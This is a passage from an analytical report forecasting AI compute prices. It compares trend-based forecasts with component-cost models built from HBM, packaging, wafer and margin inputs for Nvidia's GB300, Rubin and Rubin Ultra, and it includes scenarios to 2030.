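The table applies the formulas to Epoch's series, whose 11 quarterly changes average 8.5% with a standard deviation of 9.6%, both in logarithms. Its entries are performance per dollar as a multiple of the level in the last quarter of 2025, with 90% ranges in brackets. A value below 1 means compute became more expensive.

| Horizon | Fitted trend, using Epoch's range for the growth rate | Random walk, independent shocks | Random walk, θ = 0.63 |
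|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 (1.4–1.7) | 1.4 (1.0–2.0) | 1.4 (0.9–2.3) |
| 2 years | 2.2 (1.8–2.8) | 2.0 (1.1–3.5) | 2.0 (0.9–4.3) |
| 5 years | 7.3 (4.7–12.6) | 5.4 (1.7–18) | 5.4 (1.1–27) |

Epoch's interval of 36% to 66% describes uncertainty about the average growth rate from 2023 to 2025. It doesn't allow for new shocks after 2025, so a forecaster who uses it as a prediction range will be overconfident. The random-walk ranges are rough, since the series contains only one change of chip generation and θ comes from yearly data on other technologies. But a separate calculation, based on the nine years from the P100 to the GB300 and the 0.24 standard deviation that Farmer and Lafond found for transistors, gives a similar range. It puts the five-year gain at 7.4 times, with a range of 2.5 to 22.

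Even these ranges may be too narrow during a memory shortage. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM costs fall by about 36% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If the shocks are normally distributed, DRAM prices should rise in about one year in eight. A near-quadrupling, such as some DDR5 products reached in 2026, would be almost five standard deviations above the trend, which is practically impossible under this model. Prices for single products vary more than the yearly averages in the data, but not by enough to explain the whole gap.

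Farmer and Lafond also found that in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted. They had few forecasts that long, so the evidence for this bias is weak. Forecasts by Nagy and colleagues show the uncertainty at such distances. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

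### The record of past compute forecasts

Estimates of price-performance growth from before the current AI boom varied widely, partly because they were based on different kinds of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) collects several of them. One 2019 study found doubling times of 4.4 years with 32-bit numbers, 3.0 years with 16-bit numbers, and 1.8 years with 16-bit numbers on chips that multiply and add in one step, which are equivalent to growth of 17%, 26% and 47% a year. The last is the closest to the 49% that Epoch later measured, but it was based on only nine data points.

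Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used compute prices to forecast when AI would become transformative. Cotra assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years around 2025, which means price-performance growth of 32% a year. She expected price-performance to level off at about a million times its 2020 value.

Cotra forecast that a dollar would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, assuming that programs use roughly a third of a chip's peak speed. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and renting one on a one-year contract cost about $1.95 an hour in spring 2025. At a third of peak speed, a dollar bought about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or somewhat more in the 2020 dollars that Cotra used. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of between 1.5 and 2, which is a small error for a five-year forecast.

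*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, also concludes that the price forecast was close. It traces most of the error in Cotra's overall forecast to algorithmic progress, the better methods that reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had expected gains of about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. The essay also cites Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra used a single value for the halving time of compute prices. A distribution would have shown more uncertainty, for the same reasons that the random-walk ranges are wide.

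Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected compute prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with their answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Their median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 implied that prices would halve about every four years. Prices have fallen much faster so far, but the 2050 forecast could still prove right if progress slows.

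Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated the trend from 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across all of them, and every 2.07 years among the chips that AI researchers used. They thought the true figure was about 2.5 years, and considered anything below 2 or above 3 implausible. Epoch's 2026 estimate of 1.7 years is below that range.

Much of the difference comes from the unit of performance. The 2022 estimate used 32-bit speed, but designers have since devoted more of each chip to the shorter formats that AI uses. Epoch AI lists 32-bit speeds of 67 trillion operations per second for the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and 80 trillion for the B300 generation. At $26,000 for an H100 and $42,000 for a GB300, 32-bit performance per dollar fell by 26%, while TPP per dollar more than doubled. Our World in Data's *GPU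 computational performance per dollar* still uses 32-bit speed, so extending that series would miss most of the recent improvement.

*Predicting GPU Performance*, a second study, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, forecast when GPUs would stop getting faster. From data on 1,948 processors, they found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all gains in speed. They assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core needed a minimum number of transistors. Their model predicted that speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second.

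AMD's MI325X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 32-bit precision in October 2024, which put the best chips within the predicted final range several years early. The forecast could still hold, because the upper end of that range is about six times as high. But the model left out three-dimensional chip designs and the specialised units that provide most of an accelerator's low-precision speed, so a levelling-off in 32-bit speed would be weak evidence about the cost of AI compute.

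Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also forecast speed alone. In an online discussion of *Predicting GPU performance*, they said they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found price changes hard to estimate.

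## Building a forecast from components

The component method starts from signed contracts for next year's memory, whose prices a trend in price-performance leaves out. It first estimates what an accelerator will cost to produce, then the price its designer will charge, and finally how much computing that price buys.

### The identity

The purchase price of a unit of compute is

unit price = production cost × markup ÷ performance

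Markup is the purchase price divided by the production cost, about 5.8 for a B200. Performance is the accelerator's TPP. The change from one year to the next is

ln(unit price ratio) = ln(production cost ratio) + ln(markup ratio) − ln(performance ratio)

Each ratio is the new value divided by the old one. The production cost ratio comes from the components:

production cost ratio = 1 + (s₁ × c₁) + (s₂ × c₂) + …

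Here s is a component's share of production cost at the start of the year, and c is the percentage change in what the designer spends on it per accelerator. If the designer changes the quantity, for example by fitting more memory, c has to combine the changes in price and quantity.

For changes of a few per cent, a forecaster can skip the logarithms, add the percentage changes in production cost and markup, and subtract the percentage change in performance. This is inaccurate for large changes. If production cost rises 53%, the markup stays the same and performance rises 125%, subtraction gives a 72% fall in price per unit of performance. The true fall is 32%, because 1.53 ÷ 2.25 is 0.68.

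### One year from the late-2025 shares

The weights are Epoch AI's component shares for the last quarter of 2025. These shares add up to 101% because of rounding, so the auxiliary share is 9% here to make the total 100%. The price changes are UBS's August forecast for HBM, a wafer price increase within the 5% to 10% range that Nikkei reported for 2027, and a 15% increase for CoWoS, the middle of the reported 10% to 20% range.

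| Component | Share of production cost | Price change | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 63% | +79% | 49.8 points |
| Packaging | 15% | +15% | 2.3 points |
| Logic dies | 13% | +8% | 1.0 point |
| Auxiliary | 9% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 53 points |

Production cost rises by about 53%. If the designer keeps the same percentage margin, the purchase price also rises 53%, and the next accelerator needs 53% more TPP to keep the price per unit of TPP constant. If the designer keeps the same dollar margin and components make up a fifth of the price, the price rises by about 11%.

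With TrendForce's November forecast of a 122% rise in HBM prices, the same calculation gives an 80% rise in production cost and a 16% rise in selling price if the dollar margin stays constant. Errors in the wafer price have little effect on the result. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) cites a report that prices could rise by up to 15% in late 2026 and another 5% to 10% in 2027. Together, these increases could raise the wafer price by about a quarter, which would add three percentage points to the rise in production cost.

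A forecaster needs to update the shares after every step. At the end of the example year, HBM makes up 74% of production cost, because its price rose far more than those of the other components. If the HBM price then halved, a forecaster still using the 63% share would estimate that production cost was 5% higher than in late 2025, when it would actually be 3% lower. Shares also change when designers change the chip, so it is safest to write out next year's bill of materials in dollars and calculate the shares from it.

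### Rubin as a test

Nvidia's Rubin is a useful test because its specifications and reported prices are public. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, Nvidia rates a board of eight Rubins at 270,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second. That is 33,750 trillion each, or a TPP of 135,000, which is close to the 33,300 trillion in SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. Nvidia's headline figure of 50,000 trillion includes the speedup from sparsity, so using it would overstate the gain by almost half.

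Morgan Stanley's analysts expected Nvidia to charge large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin, according to *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* in Tom's Hardware. At 2026 component prices, a Rubin contains roughly $4,480 of HBM, $2,480 of packaging and $1,080 of logic dies. Adding a reasonable allowance of $1,000 for the board, power parts and scrap brings the total to about $9,000. A similar calculation for a GB300 gives about $6,500.

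| | GB300 | Rubin | Change | Change in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $6,500 | $9,000 | +39% | +0.33 |
| Markup | 6.5 | 6.1 | −6% | −0.06 |
| Purchase price | $42,000 | $55,000 | +31% | +0.27 |
| TPP | 60,000 | 135,000 | +125% | +0.81 |
| Price per 1,000 TPP | $700 | $407 | −42% | −0.54 |

Higher performance made a unit of compute 42% cheaper, even though every component cost went up. The markup barely changed, which is some evidence that the percentage margin stays constant between generations, but both production costs are estimates and the $55,000 figure comes from an analyst.

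A reported bill of materials for Nvidia's own module gives a rough check on the $9,000 estimate for HBM. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the cost of a "superchip", which combines two Rubins with one Vera processor, at $38,902, including $24,297 for memory. If the 576 GB of HBM accounts for about $9,000 of the memory cost, the processor's 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X must cost about $10 per gigabyte. This is plausible, since SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia paid $8 per gigabyte in early 2026 and prices were rising. The non-memory parts cost $14,600. The two Rubins account for $9,100 of that, using the estimate above, and the processor and board could easily cost the other $5,500.

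The superchip's ordinary memory costs more in total than its HBM. A forecast for a rack has to include the ordinary memory, though a forecast for the accelerator alone can leave it out.

### Published projections for racks

Most component-based projections that analysts published in 2026 cover whole racks. Morgan Stanley estimated that a rack of 72 Rubins would cost a cloud company about $7.8 million, including about $2 million for memory, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* explains that this estimate, which circulated as a "bill of materials", is the price cloud companies pay, so it already includes Nvidia's margin. A forecast that treated it as production cost and then added Nvidia's margin would count that margin twice.

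The broker Bernstein thought the $7.8 million figure rested on outdated memory prices. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein got a similar total with HBM4 at $16.60 per gigabyte, but $9.1 million with HBM4 at $53, its forecast for 2027. The rack holds 20,736 GB of HBM, so the higher price adds about $755,000 to the memory cost, while the rack's price rises by $1.3 million. Bernstein was therefore assuming that each extra dollar of memory cost adds about $1.70 to the rack's price, within the range of one to two dollars that Nvidia's reported 15% price rise suggests.

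Bernstein's $53 per gigabyte looks too high. It works out to $6.60 per gigabit, while the leaked 2027 contracts for HBM4 range from the low $3s to the high $4s. At $3.20 to $4.80 per gigabit, Bernstein's own sensitivity gives a rack price of $8.1 million to $8.6 million.

Bank of America's analysts estimate that a Rubin Ultra rack will cost about $21 million, compared with $6 million to $9 million for Rubin, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (2026). They assumed an HBM price of $18.49 per GB, with 576 GB per accelerator and about 83 TB per rack, which implies 144 accelerators per rack.

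| Rack | Estimated price | Accelerators | Price per accelerator | Price per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $4.0 million | 72 | $56,000 | $930 |
| Rubin, Morgan Stanley | $7.8 million | 72 | $108,000 | $800 |
| Rubin, Bernstein | $9.1 million | 72 | $126,000 | $940 |
| Rubin Ultra, Bank of America | $21 million | 144 | $146,000 | $540 |

Most of Rubin's advantage disappears when the whole rack is priced. A unit of TPP on a Rubin rack costs 13% less than on a GB300 rack at Morgan Stanley's price, and slightly more at Bernstein's. The accelerator got cheaper per unit of compute, while the ordinary memory, storage, switches and cooling around it got much more expensive. For buyers who care about 8-bit speed, the unit price falls by 30% to 40%, since Rubin is 3.25 times as fast as the GB300 in that format.

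The Rubin Ultra row depends on what the bank counted as one accelerator. heise online's *Kyber Rack* describes Rubin Ultra as a package with four 800 mm² compute dies instead of Rubin's two, and about double Rubin's computing power. If each of the 144 accelerators has only two dies, compute would cost $1,080 per 1,000 TPP, about a third more than in Morgan Stanley's Rubin rack.

More detailed models are behind paywalls. SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 BoM + Power* prices the Rubin rack part by part, down to the laminate in its circuit boards, and totals both cost and power use. TechInsights has estimated wafer prices for TSMC's 5, 3 and 2 nm nodes from manufacturing costs, with an outlook for the company to 2035.

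### How much memory will Rubin Ultra have?

Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, with 1 TB of HBM4E and a 4-bit speed of 100,000 trillion operations per second, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. The reported memory has kept shrinking since then, to as little as 192 GB in versions Nvidia was testing by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move to shorter memory stacks.

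The choice matters more than any plausible error in the price of memory. The table shows Rubin Ultra's estimated production cost at 2027 prices, assuming HBM at $33 per gigabyte, four N3 dies, a 9-reticle package and $2,000 for everything else. It also compares the cost per unit of TPP with that of a Rubin made at the same prices.

| HBM per Rubin Ultra | Where the figure comes from | Production cost | Cost per unit of TPP, compared with Rubin |
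|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 GB | Nvidia's announcement | $43,000 | 48% higher |
| 576 GB | Bank of America, July 2026 | $28,000 | 2% lower |
| 384 GB | TrendForce, June 2026 | $22,000 | 24% lower |
| 256 GB | Reported tests, August 2026 | $18,000 | 39% lower |

Designers respond to an expensive component by using less of it, which a forecast based on a fixed bill of materials misses. A forecaster who multiplied Rubin Ultra's announced memory capacity by the 2027 memory price would have expected the chip to make compute more expensive. Using less memory also limits the chip. A Rubin Ultra with 256 GB would have twice the arithmetic speed of a Rubin but less memory, so it would serve fewer long requests at once than expected from its TPP.

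Timing is uncertain too. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had delayed Rubin Ultra's rack to 2028. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was intact but did not directly deny the delay.

### Three scenarios to 2030

There are no signed prices and few announced chips beyond 2027, so the results below illustrate what follows from a set of inputs and are not predictions.

The simplest approach is to hold the parts fixed at what one Rubin contains (two large dies, 288 GB of HBM and a 5.5-reticle package), then forecast what those parts will cost in 2030 and how much computing the same quantity will deliver. Rubin Ultra doubles both silicon and speed, so it is not an improvement by this measure.

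| Input | 2027, all scenarios | Scarcity lasts, 2028–2030 | Prices normalise, 2028–2030 | Glut, 2028–2030 | Source grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, 288 GB | $9,500 | +5% a year | −22% a year | −36% a year | Fair for 2027, poor afterwards |
| Wafer price | +8% | +8% a year | +5% a year | Flat | Fair for 2027, poor afterwards |
| Packaging price | +15% | +5% a year | Flat | −10% a year | Fair for 2027, none afterwards |
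| Other parts | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | None, an assumption |
| TPP from the same parts | No change | Doubles by 2030 | Doubles by 2030 | Doubles by 2030 | None, an assumption |

All three scenarios use the same 2027 figure, $9,500, because makers and buyers have already settled that year's HBM contracts. This is the middle of the most likely range for eight HBM4 stacks. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean estimate of $1,300 per stack, or $10,400 for eight.

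SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply until 2030, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026). This forecast gets a poor grade because SK Hynix sells memory. TSMC has told customers to expect wafer prices on its most advanced nodes to rise every year from 2026 through at least 2029, according to Wccftech.

**Prices normalise.** This scenario follows BNP Paribas's forecast that memory prices will turn from mid-2027, with the effect reaching accelerators in 2028. HBM returns to its 2026 price by 2030, and wafer prices rise more slowly. Goldman Sachs, cited by Le Comptoir du Hardware, expects TSMC's CoWoS capacity to grow from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 290,000 in 2028, which would make further increases in packaging prices hard to sustain.

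In the glut scenario, HBM prices fall by 36% a year, the long-run average for DRAM in Farmer and Lafond's data, but from an unusually high starting point. By 2030 HBM would cost under $9 per gigabyte, about a quarter of its 2027 price. Memory makers have a lot of room to cut prices. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a Goldman stress test in which conventional DRAM prices fall 60% below the bank's forecasts and half of the long-term customers cancel.

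A fall in demand could come from outside the chip industry. Texas has about 27% of the planned power capacity of US data centres, and the governor elected there in November 2026 promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres until the state passed laws to protect residents. According to Newspim, projects already under construction would probably continue, so the risk is for 2028 and later.

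The next table gives the production cost of the Rubin parts in 2030. It then gives the 2030 price of compute that costs $100 on a Rubin in 2026, under three assumptions about Nvidia's margin. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Scenario | Production cost in 2030 (2026: $9,000) | Constant percentage margin | Constant dollar margin | Gross margin falls to 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity lasts | $16,800 | $93 | $57 | $44 |
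| Prices normalise | $9,700 | $54 | $51 | $25 |
| Glut | $6,700 | $37 | $48 | $17 |

Lasting scarcity fits best with the $93 in the first row, because buyers who are short of accelerators will accept a high margin. A glut would probably come with weaker demand for accelerators and more competition, which points to $17. The normal case is around $50, which means the price of compute falls by about 16% a year.

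A glut might also take longer to lower Nvidia's costs than the table assumes. Nvidia's supply commitments grew by another $111 billion, to $390 billion, in the quarter to October 2026, mostly because of multiyear memory agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that $203 billion of the total falls in the financial year ending in January 2028. If the memory agreements have price floors, Nvidia could keep paying more than the market price for some time.

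### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from the normal scenario, which gives $51 with a constant dollar margin or $54 with a constant percentage margin. The component ranges run from the glut scenario to the scarcity scenario. For the margin, 55% is AMD's company-wide figure and 85% is slightly above the estimate for the B200.

| Input | Range | Cost in 2030, constant dollar margin | Cost in 2030, constant percentage margin | Highest ÷ lowest |
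|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 55% to 85% | $20 to $59 | $20 to $59 | 3.0 |
| TPP from the same parts | 1.5 to 3 times | $34 to $67 | $36 to $71 | 2.0 |
| HBM price | $2,500 to $11,000 | $49 to $57 | $43 to $90 | 1.2 or 2.1 |
| Packaging price | $2,100 to $3,300 | $50 to $51 | $49 to $56 | 1.0 or 1.1 |
| Wafer price | 0% to 8% a year | $50 to $51 | $53 to $54 | 1.0 |

Nvidia's margin has the widest range of any component, and it determines how much memory prices matter. A more than fourfold difference in HBM prices changes the price of compute by a sixth if Nvidia passes on higher costs dollar for dollar, but doubles it if Nvidia maintains its percentage margin. Wafer prices make almost no difference. Even a move to N2 wafers, at 50% more per wafer, would add only about $700 to the cost of parts.

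Performance is a close second, and the range in the table may be too narrow. TPP per square millimetre of silicon grew by a factor of 4.3 between the H100 and Rubin, over about four years, and only a small part of that came from denser transistors. Another fourfold gain would lower the forecast in the normal scenario from $51 to about $25. The central assumption of a doubling is more cautious because N2 and A16 bring small density gains and designers have little room left to shorten number formats, but it is still a guess.

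### Errors that move together

A surge in demand for AI raises the prices of memory, packaging and wafers at the same time. Forecasters often ignore this link by varying each input independently, which lets the errors partly cancel.

Whether input prices rise together matters little for a one-year forecast. If HBM prices rise by 50% to 122%, packaging by 0% to 20% and wafers by 3% to 10%, production cost rises by 32% with every input at its low end and by 81% with every input at its high end. Treating the inputs as independent narrows that range by only about four percentage points, because HBM accounts for almost all of it.

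The link between component prices and the margin matters much more. The variance of the forecast error, in logs, is

V = σc² + σm² + σp² + 2ρσcσm

where σc, σm and σp are the standard deviations of the errors in production cost, markup and performance, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in production cost and markup. Treating the 2030 ranges as 90% intervals gives 0.28 for production cost, 0.33 for markup and 0.21 for performance. If cost and markup are independent, the top of the range for the price of compute is about five times the bottom. With a correlation of 0.7 it is seven times, and with a correlation of −0.5 it is between three and four times.

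The sign of the correlation between memory prices and Nvidia's margin depends on why memory prices rise. A demand surge raises memory prices and also lets Nvidia charge more, so the correlation is positive. A fault at a memory factory would raise Nvidia's costs without raising demand for its chips, so its percentage margin would probably fall. The 2026 shortage looks like the result of a demand surge. Nvidia's gross margin held at 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October, when Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of revenue. But most of the rise in HBM contract prices only takes effect in 2027, so a positive correlation is a reasonable default but not established.

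### Combining the two methods

Extending the recent trend of 45% a year in ordinary dollars gives a 4.4-fold gain in compute per dollar by 2030, so compute that costs $100 in 2026 would cost $23. The normal component scenario gives $51. Almost all of the difference comes from the assumptions about performance. If the same parts delivered 4.3 times as much TPP in 2030, as the record since the H100 would suggest, the component forecast would also be $23. A forecaster who extends the trend implicitly assumes that designers will repeat those gains, while one who builds a forecast from components has to choose a figure for performance.

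One way to combine them is to weight each forecast by how reliable it is:

weight on the component forecast = V(trend) ÷ (V(trend) + V(component))

V is the variance of each method's error, in logs. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with nine years of history and the volatility they found for transistors, gives the trend a variance of 0.064 at one year and 0.33 at four. A one-year component forecast for a chip already on sale has a variance of about 0.026, since the chip's performance is known and only its price can change. The component forecast's variance at four years, with correlated errors, is 0.36. The component method therefore gets about 70% of the weight for 2027 and just under half for 2030. Averaging the logs of the two forecasts for 2030, using that year's weights, gives a threefold gain, or about $33.

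These weights are rough, since the component variance comes from ranges set by judgment and the two methods can be wrong for the same reason. The component forecast deserves more weight when the contracts for the year are signed, the chip is announced and a single input, such as memory in 2027, has moved far from its usual path. The trend deserves more when the forecast depends on chips nobody has described yet, or when designers have time to redesign around an expensive part.

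A forecaster can also combine the methods, using component prices up to the last year that contracts cover and the trend after that. Under a constant dollar margin, a Rubin would cost about 10% more in 2027, and three years of 45% annual growth in compute per dollar from that level would bring the price of $100 of compute down to $36 by 2030. Under a constant percentage margin, a Rubin would cost about 61% more in 2027, and the same compute would cost $53 by 2030. Like Farmer and Lafond's random walk, this method starts from the latest price instead of the old trend line.

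Either method gives a forecast for one chip, but buyers spend on a mix of chips. In the quarter to October 2026, Rubin accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. A dollar spent on a Rubin bought 72% more TPP than one spent on a GB300, so if the other 81% went to GB300s at an unchanged price, the average dollar bought about 13% more than it would have without Rubin. The rest of Rubin's gain will show up in the average in 2027, when higher prices will offset part of it.
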